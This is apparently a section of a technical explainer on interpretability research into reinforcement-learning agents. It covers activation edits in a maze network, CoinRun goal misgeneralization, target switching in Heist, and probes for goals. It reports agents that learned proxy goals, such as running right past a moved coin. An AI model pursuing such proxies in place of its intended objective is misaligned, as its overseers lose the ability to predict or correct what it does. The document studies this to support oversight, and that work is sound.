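Resampling writes only values that the network has computed itself. This rules out the +5.5 problem, but the combination of values may still be unnatural. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with natural activations that fill a disc of radius r in two dimensions. Combining the first coordinate of the point (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, about 1.41r from its center. They prove that, with enough such swaps, some will land outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinates.

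In the maze, resampling combines eleven channels from one maze with 117 from another. If the cheese is in different places in the two mazes, the two groups of channels encode conflicting positions, at least to the extent that the 117 also encode the cheese's position. The new position might even be a wall in the mouse's maze. The same-position condition partly controls for this, because it also mixes channels from two mazes, but the cheese is in the same place in both. The 11% of actions that changed in that condition is therefore a rough estimate of the effect of mixing, combined with the effect of whatever else the eleven channels encode.

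A mismatch is not always harmful. If the next layer uses only the sum of two activations, adding 1 to one and subtracting 1 from the other may give a combination that the network has never produced, but nothing downstream changes. Grant and colleagues argue that whether an unnatural state is a problem depends on what the experimenter wants to claim. Showing only that an edit can steer the mouse doesn't require a natural state, but showing that the mouse normally uses the edited channels to find its destination requires either a natural state or a good reason to think that the difference doesn't matter.

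### Keeping edits close to natural activations

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common edits push activations away from their natural distribution: adding the average difference between two groups, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping learned sets of coordinates between two inputs. In all three cases, the edited activations differed more from natural ones than natural ones differ from each other.

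Their remedy applies to the third kind. It adds a penalty while a training procedure learns which coordinates to swap, and the penalty pulls each edited state toward the average of natural states that have the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without making the edits less accurate. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training with the penalty alone cut the average discrepancy from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned edits transferred better to classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues warn that the penalty reduces but does not eliminate the risk of activating a hidden pathway, and they have no general method for telling harmful discrepancies from harmless ones.

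A later approach, manifold steering, edits activations by moving them along a manifold (a curve or curved surface) instead of a straight line. It was introduced by Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. The activations for an ordered set of concepts often lie along a curve. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the activations for the days of the week form a loop. If Monday were at (1, 0) on a circle and the opposite side of the week at (−1, 0), the straight line between them would pass through (0, 0), which doesn't represent any day. To avoid this, Wurgaft and colleagues fit a curve through the average activations for each day and moved along it.

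Moving along the curve shifted the model's answer steadily from one day to the next, while moving along the straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbors. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary of the research by the interpretability company Goodfire, includes a demonstration in which the straight line also moved the answer toward words that aren't days. The researchers scored each route by how far the model's outputs strayed from its unedited outputs. For days of the week, the score was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. Over four tasks, the curve was better by a factor of 2.8 on average.

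Their experiment closest to the maze uses Mountain Car, a simple control problem where a car must build up momentum to leave a valley. They trained a network to predict the next video frame, then edited the part of its activations that represents the car's position, changing it from −0.4 to 0.4 in 20 steps. When the edits followed the curve, the predicted frames showed the car rolling smoothly up the hill. When they followed the straight line, the car became blurred or appeared in an ambiguous place, then jumped to the end.

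The straight line fails because the curve folds back on itself, so positions that are far apart on the hill can have nearly identical activations. Distances between the network's outputs correlated at 0.99 with distances along the curve between the same positions, but at only 0.06 with straight-line distances. The experiment shows that an edit can move a represented position cleanly, but no agent chose actions in it, so it doesn't test whether anything pursues that position.

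A maze channel has the same kind of geometry. Suppose channel 55 is 0.6 in the cell that contains the cheese and −0.2 everywhere else. Halfway along the straight line between the state with cheese in cell 3 and the state with cheese in cell 12, both cells are at 0.2, so the channel has two faint peaks. A cheese halfway between the two cells would produce one full peak around cell 7 or 8. To move the cheese gradually, an experimenter should slide the peak across the grid rather than fade one peak out and another in. The +5.5 edit puts the peak in a natural position but makes it unnaturally high.

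Wurgaft and colleagues concede that their tasks are unusually convenient. They knew in advance how the days or positions were arranged, and the model's output was the concept itself. Their method could also work for position in a maze, which has a known arrangement, but it would be much harder to apply to a goal with no obvious map. Natural outputs are also not enough to diagnose a goal. In Grant and colleagues' example, the edited network produced an ordinary answer through a highly unusual mechanism. Similarly, a mouse that walks competently to the edited square may be using a mechanism it never uses to reach cheese.

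Even a realistic edit does not show how the later layers turn a peak into a path. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* places the maze work among studies that find what a network represents without analyzing the algorithm it learned. Retargeting shows that the later layers respond to a location, but it does not explain the rule they use to choose one.

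## Whether the CoinRun agent represents the coin

Mini and colleagues found eleven channels in the maze network that tracked the cheese's position. Nobody has found an equally clear representation of the coin in CoinRun, and the studies that looked for one seem to disagree. One team found a feature that responded to coins, while another concluded that its agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. If an agent does not represent the coin, it resembles the coin-blind toy agent, and there is no coin representation to edit.

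### A coin feature and two blinding edits

In 2020 a team of interpretability researchers trained a CoinRun agent for about 2 billion timesteps on ordinary levels, where the coin is at the end. The trained agent failed about 1 level in 200. Its network had no memory. Its critic in effect estimated the probability that the agent would finish the level, discounted slightly for time. The team wanted to know which objects on the screen raised or lowered that estimate.

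They used attribution, which divides an output among the activations that produced it. Let a be the activations of one hidden layer and F the rest of the computation, from that layer to the critic's output. The share of activation i is

$$\text{attribution}_i = a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

The formula scales the layer up from zero to its actual values and averages the output's sensitivity to activation i over that range. The attributions add up to F(a) − F(0). Averaging matters when an output levels off. If F(a) = min(a, 1) and a is 2, the sensitivity at the actual value is 0, which would suggest that the activation contributes nothing. The average sensitivity from 0 to 2 is 0.5, and multiplying it by the activation's value of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the amount the activation added to the output.

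They studied the third of five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels. To reduce these to a few readable features, they collected attributions from a few thousand observations and applied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers by combining a few patterns. Each pattern is a direction, or weighted mix of channels, and most directions were close to a single channel. In one analysis, the four main directions matched buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right.

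Coins usually raised the critic's estimate. Once, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single timestep because the agent misidentified a curved yellow-brown background shape next to a wall as a coin.

The team then tested two of the features by editing the network's weights. For a feature with direction v, they multiplied the weights of the next layer by

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{T}}{\|v\|^2}$$

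which removes the part of the activations that lies along v. If v is (1, 0), the activations (3, 2) become (0, 2). The edit is permanent, but its effect is the same as ablating that direction at every position and every timestep. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by the object that caused the failure.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
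|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each edit increased the intended kind of failure and left the others almost unchanged. The rise for enemies moving right may be a side effect of enemies changing direction. But the edits only partly blinded the agent. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised failures by about 32 percentage points, while the buzzsaw edit raised them by about 12, or 39% as much. Repeated editing raised this to around 50% before it harmed other abilities, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

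The team did not edit the agent to stop it from detecting coins. On ordinary levels that edit would have shown little, because an agent that runs to the end of the level normally touches the coin there whether or not it can detect it.

The coin's positive attribution is also hard to interpret on those levels. In the team's example, the critic's estimate should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the long wall behind it, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The result is nearly the same either way, as it was for the toy agents with different weights. This evidence also concerns only the critic, not the policy.

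### The same tools on levels with a moved coin

The goal misgeneralization paper began as *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021). The same team ran the network published by the 2020 researchers on levels where the coin had been moved. Like the team's own agents, the network ran past the coin unless it happened to bump into it. This is the best evidence that a CoinRun agent can have a coin feature without pursuing coins.

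They then applied the 2020 tools to the levels with moved coins. The critic generally no longer gave the coin positive attribution. When they repeated the factorization on these levels, the single coin feature no longer appeared. Several features had coins among their strongest examples, but mixed with buzzsaws or colored ground. The team called these results somewhat inconclusive and suspected that the network's detection of coins depended on what was around them.

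The lead researcher of the 2020 study replied with several objections. The network was trained on the original version of CoinRun, but the altered levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the gray squares that show the agent's speed in the top left of the screen, so the coin's position was not the only change. The missing squares could matter for this feature because the 2020 team had found that the coin direction also responds strongly to the speed display when the agent is running right at full speed.

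Another objection was that the team had used the altered levels both to select the most important directions and to measure attribution. If the critic gives the coin less weight on those levels, the factorization may omit the coin direction even though the network still computes it. Selecting the directions on ordinary levels and then measuring their attribution on altered ones would avoid this.

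Even a real drop in attribution has two possible causes. Suppose the coin activates its direction at 2 and each unit adds 0.03 to the critic's estimate, for a total of 0.06. If the total falls to 0.03, the coin may be activating the direction only half as much, meaning the network detects a coin less well away from the wall. Or the later layers may be half as sensitive to the direction, meaning the network detects the coin equally well but makes less use of it. The researcher guessed that both were happening, and measuring the activations directly would test this.

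The pictures used to label the features can also mislead, since they show only the most extreme examples. A feature that responds weakly to coins may still have coins in most of its pictures. In the 2020 study, one feature's pictures all contained buzzsaws, but the feature often responded to platforms without buzzsaws.

### The critic's proxy and the policy's

In the 2022 version of the paper, Langosco and colleagues tested the critic more directly by showing it similar scenes with and without a coin, using 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They conclude that the critic, too, had learned to value the end of the level. They also mapped how sensitive the estimate was to each pixel and found that it was at least as sensitive to the end wall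 as to the coin, though they concede that the coin might still matter somewhat.

However, the critic and the policy learned different proxies for the coin. The critic favored the end wall, and the policy favored moving right. In the levels with a permeable end wall, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually was in training. A policy that agreed with the critic would have stopped there or come back, but the actual policy kept moving right. An edit to the layers they share can therefore change the critic's estimate without changing what the agent does, so an experimenter has to measure both.

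The results for this critic seem to conflict with the 2020 study, where coins raised the critic's estimate. The earlier agent had ten times as much training and a network designed to be easy to interpret, which could explain the difference. The effect may also be small enough to be hard to see in an average over many different scenes, since the imagined coin raised the earlier critic's estimate by three percentage points.

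Scores can't settle whether the agent represents the coin either. In the comparison by Armstrong and colleagues, the trained agent collected a randomly placed coin 3.63 percentage points more often than the policy that only made rightward moves. They tested on 50,000 levels, so the gap is unlikely to be chance if the baseline policy played a similar number. But the trained agent also avoids monsters and lava and gets stuck less often, so it covers more of each level and will touch more coins even if it never detects one. Armstrong and colleagues find this explanation plausible.

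The invisible coin that Shah and colleagues used gives a fairer baseline because, with it, the agent's other skills are equal. Armstrong and colleagues note that their scores differ a lot from those of Langosco and colleagues, one of whom confirmed that the two groups used different baselines.

Armstrong and colleagues also showed that a learner can tell the coin from the end of the level without any reward on the altered levels. Their algorithm, ACE, compared images from 50 altered levels with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and produced two hypotheses about what the reward was for, one matching reaching the end and the other getting the coin. After a person picked the second hypothesis and the agent trained on it, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. ACE is proprietary and its inventors work for the company that owns it, so outsiders can't easily check the result.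 If the result holds, the agents' failure to pursue the coin comes from how they learn rather than from difficulty seeing the coin.

### An agent that asks for help

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) make the strongest claim that the agent does not represent the coin, in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent on ordinary CoinRun levels and an expert on levels with a randomly placed coin. The first agent then played the altered levels and could ask the expert to choose its next action. They wanted the agent to ask as soon as something looked unfamiliar, such as a coin in the middle of the level.

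In one set of methods, the agent asked for help when its action probabilities showed uncertainty. It rarely asked when it reached the coin and mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent notices at that point that there is no coin. But in training the level ends as soon as the agent reaches the coin by the wall, so standing at the wall while the level continues is unfamiliar in itself. Putting a coin there that doesn't end the level would distinguish the two explanations.

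They next trained an anomaly detector on observations from ordinary levels. One version used the raw images, and another used activations from the agent's penultimate layer. The second version triggered requests for help throughout the level, and these did not correlate with a coin appearing in the middle. It did about as well as requesting help at random moments.

To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on the altered levels to decide, at each step, whether the agent or the expert should act. The controller that saw the raw image handed control to the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller that saw only the penultimate activations did so 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges, where the agent has to decide whether to jump. They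 infer that the agent's internal state doesn't capture the coin's existence.

That inference goes further than the evidence. The second controller learned by trial and error, like the agent itself, and could have left information about the coin unused. It had little need for it, because many of the coins in its training levels were on ledges, where the expert could see them after taking over. Both controllers collected the coin more often than the other methods and the expert playing alone. The controller's request rate also varied with the coin's presence (6.1% versus 13.4%), though ledges may account for this.

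The choice of layer also matters. The penultimate layer is just before the action probabilities, and training does little to preserve information there that the actions don't depend on. The coin feature in the 2020 study was in the middle of the network. Trinh and colleagues blame the training algorithm, PPO, for failing to capture things not immediately relevant to reward, but the 2020 agent was also trained with PPO.

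A follow-up with some of the same researchers, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), compared 23 methods of learning when to hand over control, using 19 environments. No method was consistently best, and all fell far short of the best achievable policy. The comparison measured performance and didn't directly test what the CoinRun agent represents, so it doesn't resolve the question.

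### Why a policy might ignore the coin

In ordinary CoinRun, going right helps from the start of the level, while the coin comes into view only near the end. An agent may therefore learn to go right first, and a maze experiment suggests that it would then learn little from the coin. In that experiment, reported in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object with a certain color and shape, then trained many of them further on a second object. They then offered the agents pairs of objects and recorded which one each agent reached first.

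When the two training objects shared a feature, such as being a cross, the agents came to value that feature more. They valued the second object's new feature much less than they would have if the objects had shared nothing. Some features also influenced the agents' choices more than others from the beginning, with shape usually mattering more than color.

A simple learning rule from psychology, of the kind that inspired Brown and Young's own model, produces this effect. Let the coin's weight and the end's weight both grow in proportion to the reward that is still unexplained:

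$$\Delta w_c = \Delta w_e = \eta\,(1 - w_c - w_e)$$

where η is a small learning rate. If both weights start at 0, they end at 0.5 each. If the end's weight is already 0.8 when the coin begins to matter, they share the remaining 0.2, and the coin ends at only 0.1. Brown and Young measured choices and not activations, so their result can explain why a policy gives the coin little weight, but not whether the network detects it.

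### Not represented, or represented but unused

A visible coin changes some pixels, so it always changes the first layer's activations. For the network to represent the coin, some activations should also distinguish coins from similar-looking things, ideally wherever the coin is.

Most of the findings fit an agent that detects coins partway through the network but barely uses that information afterwards. The 2020 team found a coin feature in a middle layer, Trinh and colleagues found none just before the output, and Langosco and colleagues found no effect on the critic's output. But the later agents were different and may never have learned a coin feature, or may have learned one that works only beside the end wall. The 2020 agent's false coin was next to a wall, which is consistent with the last possibility.

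Differences in architecture or training could also make an existing feature hard to find. The 2020 team found that cutting the number of convolutional layers from twelve to five concentrated the object features in one layer instead of spreading them over several. Langosco and colleagues used the deeper design. The number of training levels also matters. Two researchers rated about 20% of the features as interpretable on average in the 2020 team's agents trained on 100 levels, compared with about 84% in those trained on 100,000. The ratings were subjective, and the team considers its explanation, that diverse training produces interpretable features, highly unproven.

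As in the toy model, behavior alone can't distinguish these cases. A realistic edit can't either, because if a network has no memory, replacing all the activations in a layer with those from the same level with the coin elsewhere has the same effect as moving the coin, and we already know the agent runs past a moved coin.

The first step is therefore to read the activations, using pairs of levels that differ only in the coin. The wall has to stay in place, and the pairs should include coins beside the wall and coins in the middle of the level. The possible explanations predict different results:

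| Does a middle layer distinguish coin from no coin? | Beside the end wall | In the middle of the level |
|---|---|---|
| The network has no coin feature | no | no |
| The feature works only beside the wall | yes | no |
| The network detects coins anywhere but the policy ignores them | yes | yes |

Failure to find a coin representation is convincing only if the same method can find something the network is known to detect. Buzzsaws are a good control, since blinding an agent to them makes it die more often. The search should also cover combinations of channels, because *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target?* found that regions of strong negative activation, rather than specialized channels, marked the agent's targets. A positive result also needs a control, such as the same probe on a network with random weights.

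If the activations distinguish the coin, the next step is to ablate and strengthen the feature, recording the action probabilities and the critic's estimate separately. If only the critic's estimate changes, the network uses the coin to predict reward but not to choose actions. If neither changes, even when the experimenter removes or restores the feature at natural strength in many different scenes, the network probably doesn't use the feature.

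Another check would be to freeze the convolutional layers of an agent that runs right and retrain only the later layers on levels with randomly placed coins. If the agent soon learns to go for the coin, the frozen layers already carried enough information to find it. Repeating the retraining with frozen random convolutional layers would show how much of that success does not depend on what the agent had learned.

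## Location, target or direction: what the edited feature stands for

Mini and colleagues first reported their maze results in a 2023 post, which opens with the claim that they had modified the network's goals. They described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. One reader commented that the channel was at least as likely to encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is, because that belief is what should change when someone moves the cheese. If channel 55 does encode this belief, editing it leaves the agent's goal unchanged and only misleads the agent about where the cheese is.

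### Belief or motivation

Turner replied that he considers a change in where the agent represents the cheese to be a change in its cheese-seeking motivation. He means a part of the network's computation that attracts the agent to a location in the maze, and that location tracks the cheese when the maze contains any. Channel 55 is one component of that part. In his view, every motivation consists of simple operations that are not themselves motivations, so anyone who looks closely at one component will wonder where the motivation is.

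Grietzer suggested instead that several channels track the cheese but seem to start different computations, each making the mouse more likely to pursue it under slightly different conditions. He called each channel a perceptual gate to one of these computations. This would explain why edits to channel 42 work only in some parts of the maze while edits to channel 55 work more widely. But this difference is weak evidence against the view that the channels all encode one belief, since later layers could also use copies of that belief in different ways.

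*Internal Target Information for AI Oversight*, a short post about reading an agent's aims from its internals, gives a thermostat example that makes the dispute easier to settle. The thermostat measures the room's temperature r, compares it with a fixed target T, and heats or cools accordingly. Suppose the room is at 18 degrees and T is 21. If we add 7 to every reading, the thermostat starts cooling, because 25 is above 21. If we instead subtract 7 from T, it also starts cooling, because 18 is above 14. With either edit, it stops cooling at 14 degrees and behaves the same way at every temperature, because its decision depends only on T − r.

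To tell whether the edited number is a belief or a goal, we therefore have to look at what changes it when nobody is editing it, since the effect of an edit can't distinguish the two. A temperature reading changes with the room, while the target temperature stays the same. By this standard channel 55 is a reading, because its peak follows the cheese around the maze even though the mouse often ignores cheese far from the training corner. If the channel stood for the mouse's current destination, the peak should move or fade when the mouse heads for the corner instead. We could check this directly by comparing the peak's height at decision squares where the mouse turns toward the cheese with its height at those where it doesn't.

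But a belief about the cheese would not move the mouse unless something later in the network made cheese attractive. Mini and colleagues point out that the network could instead have used the cheese's position, for example, as a landmark for working out where the top right is. In that case, editing channel 55 to put the cheese on the left while channel 88 still had it on the right could have badly damaged the mouse's navigation. Instead, the mouse often walked competently to the edited place, so the later layers treat the position as somewhere to go, as Turner's definition requires.

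The reader was right about the channel, and the claim to have modified the network's goals was too strong. Editing can still diagnose the agent's goals, because an experimenter can change what the agent represents as true, leave its goals unchanged, and see where it goes.

The objection is stronger when the purpose is control. In a follow-up, the same reader argued that editing beliefs won't reliably control an agent that makes complicated plans. Suppose a robot's task is to put red balls in a blue basket. Changing where it believes the basket is will send it to the wrong place, but won't make it prefer a green basket. To do that, an experimenter would have to find and edit whatever makes it prefer the blue one, which the reader would call the agent's values. The maze team agreed that retargeting a highly capable agent this way was probably impractical, and said the main attraction of the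 work was learning how training builds motivations.

### Three edits that can produce the same move

The toy agent can show how to tell what an edit has changed. Take the coin-seeker, with weights (1, 0), at x = 5 on a level with the coin at 2 and the end at 10. Its score is −3, so it goes left. At least three edits make it go right:

- A location edit writes 10 into its coin position.
- A target edit swaps its weights to (0, 1), so that it seeks the end.
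- A direction edit writes 5 into the score itself.

All three give a score of 5. To separate them, we leave the edit in place and change the situation. (The agent can stand at 12 if the wall at the end is permeable, as in the CoinRun experiment described earlier.)

| Situation | No edit | Location edit | Target edit | Direction edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent at 5, coin at 2, end at 10 | −3, left | 5, right | 5, right | 5, right |
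| Agent at 12, coin at 2, end at 10 | −10, left | −2, left | −2, left | 5, right |
| Agent at 12, coin at 2, end at 14 | −10, left | −2, left | 2, right | 5, right |

Once the agent is past 10, the direction edit still sends it right, while the other two send it back. Moving the end to 14 then distinguishes those two, because the agent with new weights heads for 14 and the agent with a false coin position still heads for 10.

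The maze edits behave like location edits. The experimenter changes the same activation at every step, yet the mouse turns up, down, left and right as the path requires, so the edit can't be a command to move in one direction. In the successful cases, the mouse also goes to the edited location instead of the real cheese. An edit that only passed "pursue cheese" to the later layers would have sent it to the real cheese.

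If an agent goes to the place where the experimenter moved an object's representation, we can conclude that the object attracts it, at least in situations like the one tested. If it keeps away from that place, as a CoinRun agent should with a buzzsaw, we can conclude that it avoids the object. Both conclusions are about what the agent wanted before the edit, and they don't imply that it has acquired a new goal.

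### Locations the network keeps

An agent has to keep track of more than the things it wants, so finding an object's position in its network is weaker evidence of its goal than editing that position. *High-level interpretability*, a September 2023 post on detecting an AI's objectives, tried to infer what an agent pursues from the locations its network retains. It defines an objective as the criterion by which the agent's internal machinery selects actions that lead to its target outcome. For a mouse that seeks cheese, this criterion has to include the cheese's current position but should not include a red gem that doesn't affect the mouse's choices.

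The researchers trained probes on most convolutional layers of several maze networks with the same architecture. The cheese's position was easier to read from the middle and later layers of a network trained to reach cheese than from those of a network that goes to the top right or one with random weights. This fits the idea that training preserves information the policy uses and lets the rest degrade.

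A later experiment used mazes containing both cheese and a red gem. Probes could read the positions of the cheese and the mouse from the middle and later layers of the cheese-seeking network, but the gem's position was about as hard to read as in the random network. The gem's position was also harder to read than the cheese's from the raw image, so part of the difference may come from the probes. However, the mouse's position was even harder to read from the image, and probes read it easily from the later layers.

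The network needs the mouse's own position to choose a path, but that position isn't a goal. Probes can therefore narrow the search to information the agent uses, but they don't separate its goals from the other things it has to know. According to the post, its criteria can't distinguish an objective from other information used to choose actions, such as a model of the world.

It also retracts its use of probe accuracy as a measure of how much information a layer holds about an object. A commenter pointed out that no layer can hold more information about the cheese than the image it was computed from, so if the probes measured information, their scores could never rise from one layer to the next. Probe accuracy instead measures how easily a simple classifier can extract the information.

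### Channel 121 and "go up"

In the last convolutional layer of the maze network, some channels stand for a move. The July 2023 study that labeled channel 73 "go right" also found a channel for going up, channel 121. It first compared two mazes that differed in the position of one wall, so that the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese in the first maze and right in the second. Channel 121's activations summed to 36.7 in the first maze and 1.9 in the second. The researcher also rotated both mazes, for eight cases in all. The sum was above 35 in the two cases where the path led up and never exceeded 10.4 in the others.

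As with channel 73, a high total reliably indicated the direction of the cheese only when the cheese was in its training area. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse's most likely move from a decision square with a total above 30 was still up in about 95% of 1,000 mazes, though this usually didn't lead to the cheese. The final layers seem to turn a high total into a move up whether or not the cheese is in that direction.

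To test this, the researcher set channel 121 to zero and let the mouse play 1,000 mazes with the cheese exactly in the bottom right corner. The mazes were 15 by 15 squares because the mouse almost never finds cheese in that corner of the largest ones. The unedited mouse reached the cheese in 40% of the mazes, and the edited mouse in 52%. The edited mouse reached cheese that the unedited mouse missed in 15.7% of mazes, and missed cheese that the unedited mouse reached in 3.5%. Zero is a reasonable replacement value for this channel because its value is often close to zero. It would be a poor choice for some other channels in that layer, one of which ranges from about 20 to 55.

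The simpler explanation for the higher success rate is that the edit removed an upward push, not that it made the mouse care more about cheese. The mouse starts in the bottom left, so it seldom needs to go up to reach cheese in the bottom right. The two success rates alone can't distinguish these explanations. If the simpler one is right, the same edit should make the mouse find the cheese less often in mazes with the cheese in the top left. That comparison would show whether the edit changes a direction or a preference.

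A direction edit therefore shows only that the feature influences the agent's moves, not why the agent was moving that way. In the toy agent, overwriting the score has the same effect on a coin-seeker and an end-seeker. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to edit the network at a point where it still represents the coin and the end separately.

Another reader of the original maze post suggested finding the point where the network begins to plan its moves by subtracting the cheese at different layers. Subtracting it from the image's pixels deletes it from the picture, so the mouse behaves as if there were no cheese. The reader expected the subtraction to keep working in later layers that still decode the image, and to stop working where planning has begun. The late channels give a reason to expect this, because they have high values only around the mouse. A difference computed at the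 starting square would therefore apply to the wrong part of the grid once the mouse has moved.

Direction channels are still useful for locating the failure. Channel 121 already has high values on paths that lead to the top right instead of the cheese, so much of the competition between the cheese and the corner must take place before the last convolutional layer. The researcher hypothesizes that many components each push toward one action, some toward the cheese and some toward the corner, and that the final layers add up these pushes. No single channel decides the outcome, and setting the 16 channels that seemed most important for the original pair of mazes to zero changed the policy a great deal, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese.

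### Switching targets in Heist

The cheese agent only ever had one kind of object to find, so its network didn't need to track which object came next. An agent playing Heist, another Procgen game, does need to track this, because it has to collect up to three keys, always blue, then green, then red, to open the locks on the way to a gem. For a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, a researcher trained an agent on Heist for about 800 million steps, using a network with five convolutional layers instead of the maze network's 15.

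The first experiment used a T-shaped maze with a single object at the end of one arm. The researcher recorded one walk through the maze and, at each step, swapped the object for each of the other three and recorded the activations again. The same channels responded to all four objects, but at different levels. The average activations rose and fell together over the walk. Their average correlation was 0.956 in one late convolutional layer and 0.931 in the next. The researcher concluded that the network identifies its target by the size of the activations in shared channels.

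But in this maze, the object at the end of the arm is the only thing to collect, so its identity and the agent's target are confounded. The activations may differ just because a blue key looks different from a green one. To help separate identity from target, the researcher built a cross-shaped maze without locks, with a different object in each arm, and added the same number to every activation in one layer. Without the edit, the agent took the blue key first 93% of the time. An offset of +4.8 in the last convolutional layer made it take the green key first 94% of the time, and −5.8 made it take the red key first 52% of the time. The edited agent could still find its way around, although larger offsets made it more likely to collect nothing.

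The effect of an offset varied by layer. In the second layer tested, an offset of only +0.3 sent the agent to the red key 75% of the time, whereas later in the network a negative offset favored that key. Steering the agent to the gem worked best in the first layer, where it took the gem first 50% of the time, compared with 3% for the last convolutional layer. The researcher couldn't predict which offset would produce which target.

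The offsets look like target edits by the standard of the toy table, but other explanations are possible. If each object always stayed in the same arm, an offset that favored one direction would look like one that favored one key. The write-up mentions varying the objects' positions within the arms. Exchanging the keys between arms and repeating the offset would show whether it favors a key or a direction.

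The second explanation is again that the edit changes what the agent believes and leaves its goal of collecting the keys in order unchanged. In unedited games, the researcher found that a channel's average activation jumps whenever the agent collects something. In one channel it rose from −12.6 at the start of a game to −0.8 near the end. Adding 4.8 therefore makes the activations resemble those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone. The agent may go for the green key because its network represents the blue one as already collected. The researcher gives this explanation for the positive offset, but it doesn't cover the negative one. An offset of −5.8 should make the activations resemble those from earlier in the game and strengthen the preference for blue, and the researcher isn't sure why the agent goes for red instead.

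### What the clamping test adds

The jumps come from particular places in the maze. Activations are strongly negative in the regions the agent still has to visit, and when it collects an object, the activations around that spot rise to near zero. The researcher calls this spatial gating, and tested it by setting the activations in three arms of the cross-shaped maze to zero without changing the walls or objects. The agent went to the fourth arm every time.

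When the researcher then shuffled the objects among the arms, the agent avoided the zeroed arms whichever object was there. Of the layer's 32 channels, 13 were enough to produce this effect every time, and removing one of the 13 lowered the success rate by as much as 25%.

Setting the activations to zero is the most convincing of the Heist edits, because zero is a value they often take, and the researcher also considers it the strongest causal evidence. But it supports a different claim from the offsets. It repels the agent from an arm whatever the arm contains, so it is a location edit that changes how the network marks a place. It shows that the agent heads for regions marked as unfinished, but not that the size of the activations determines which key the agent pursues.

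In another set of edits, the researcher tested that claim more directly by setting a channel to a chosen value at one location and recording which object the agent went for. Different values in the same channel sent the agent to different objects. However, most of the successful edits needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal activations. The researcher warns that such edits exploit structure in the network's weights instead of imitating its normal operation. Like the +5.5 edit in the maze, they don't show that the network normally chooses its target this way.

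Channels might also be shared because each one mixes several features, one for each object. The researcher checked this by training sparse autoencoders on two layers, with four times as many features as channels. The reconstructed activations preserved 99.6% of the agent's performance in one layer and 102% in the other. Individual features still redirected the agent to several objects, depending on the value the feature was set to. This makes the mixing explanation less likely, but the same warning about extreme values applies to these edits.

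The researcher trained probes on the activations of one layer at a time to predict which object came next and which direction the agent should move. The results showed roughly where in the network the target is selected.

| Layer | Next object | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layer 1a | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| Convolutional layer 2a | 96.6% | 42.7% |
| Convolutional layer 3a | 99.3% | 63.6% |
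| Convolutional layer 4a | 97.6% | 51.7% |
| Fully connected layer 1 | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| Fully connected layer 2 | 76.8% | 67.3% |
| Fully connected layer 3 | 20.4% | 21.1% |

The researcher interprets this as two stages, in which the convolutional layers identify the target and the fully connected layers turn it into a direction. The evidence supports the first stage well but the second less clearly, because direction was almost as easy to read from layer 3a as from the second fully connected layer. The results for the first and last layers are also puzzling. Five individual channels in the first layer each detected the blue key with more than 90% accuracy, but a probe on the whole layer, which includes those channels, did no better than chance. The chance result in the last layer more likely reflects a problem with the probe than a loss of information, because an agent that navigates well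 must carry information about direction through to its output.

If an edit makes the agent pursue a different object wherever the objects are, the network probably has a changeable setting for its current target and can pursue either object. The edit doesn't show which object the agent pursues without it. To find that out, an experimenter has to read the setting in an unedited run, and the edit helps by confirming that this is the right setting to read. The Heist offsets come close to demonstrating such a setting, but they don't establish it until someone separates the target from the agent's representation of how far the game has progressed.

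### When no activation holds the target

In the toy agent, the weights w_c and w_e, rather than an activation, determine the target. These weights stay the same from one observation to the next, so no latent edit could switch the target. A real agent's target can also be fixed by its weights. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a preliminary study, looked for representations of goals in an agent that plays Craftax, a survival game in which it gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. The agent was a transformer, a network that processes a sequence of past observations. It had about 5 million weights and was trained for a billion steps.

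The researcher trained linear probes to predict which of several goals the agent was pursuing. The probes were very accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observation, because what the agent can see and what it is carrying usually make the best next step obvious. Adding the probes' directions to the activations didn't make the agent pursue other goals. The researcher concludes that the agent doesn't represent its goals explicitly.

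The probe result alone can't support that conclusion. If the observation predicts the goal almost perfectly, a probe on the activations can hardly do better, even when the network represents the goal. The failed steering is better evidence, though it rules out only the directions these probes found.

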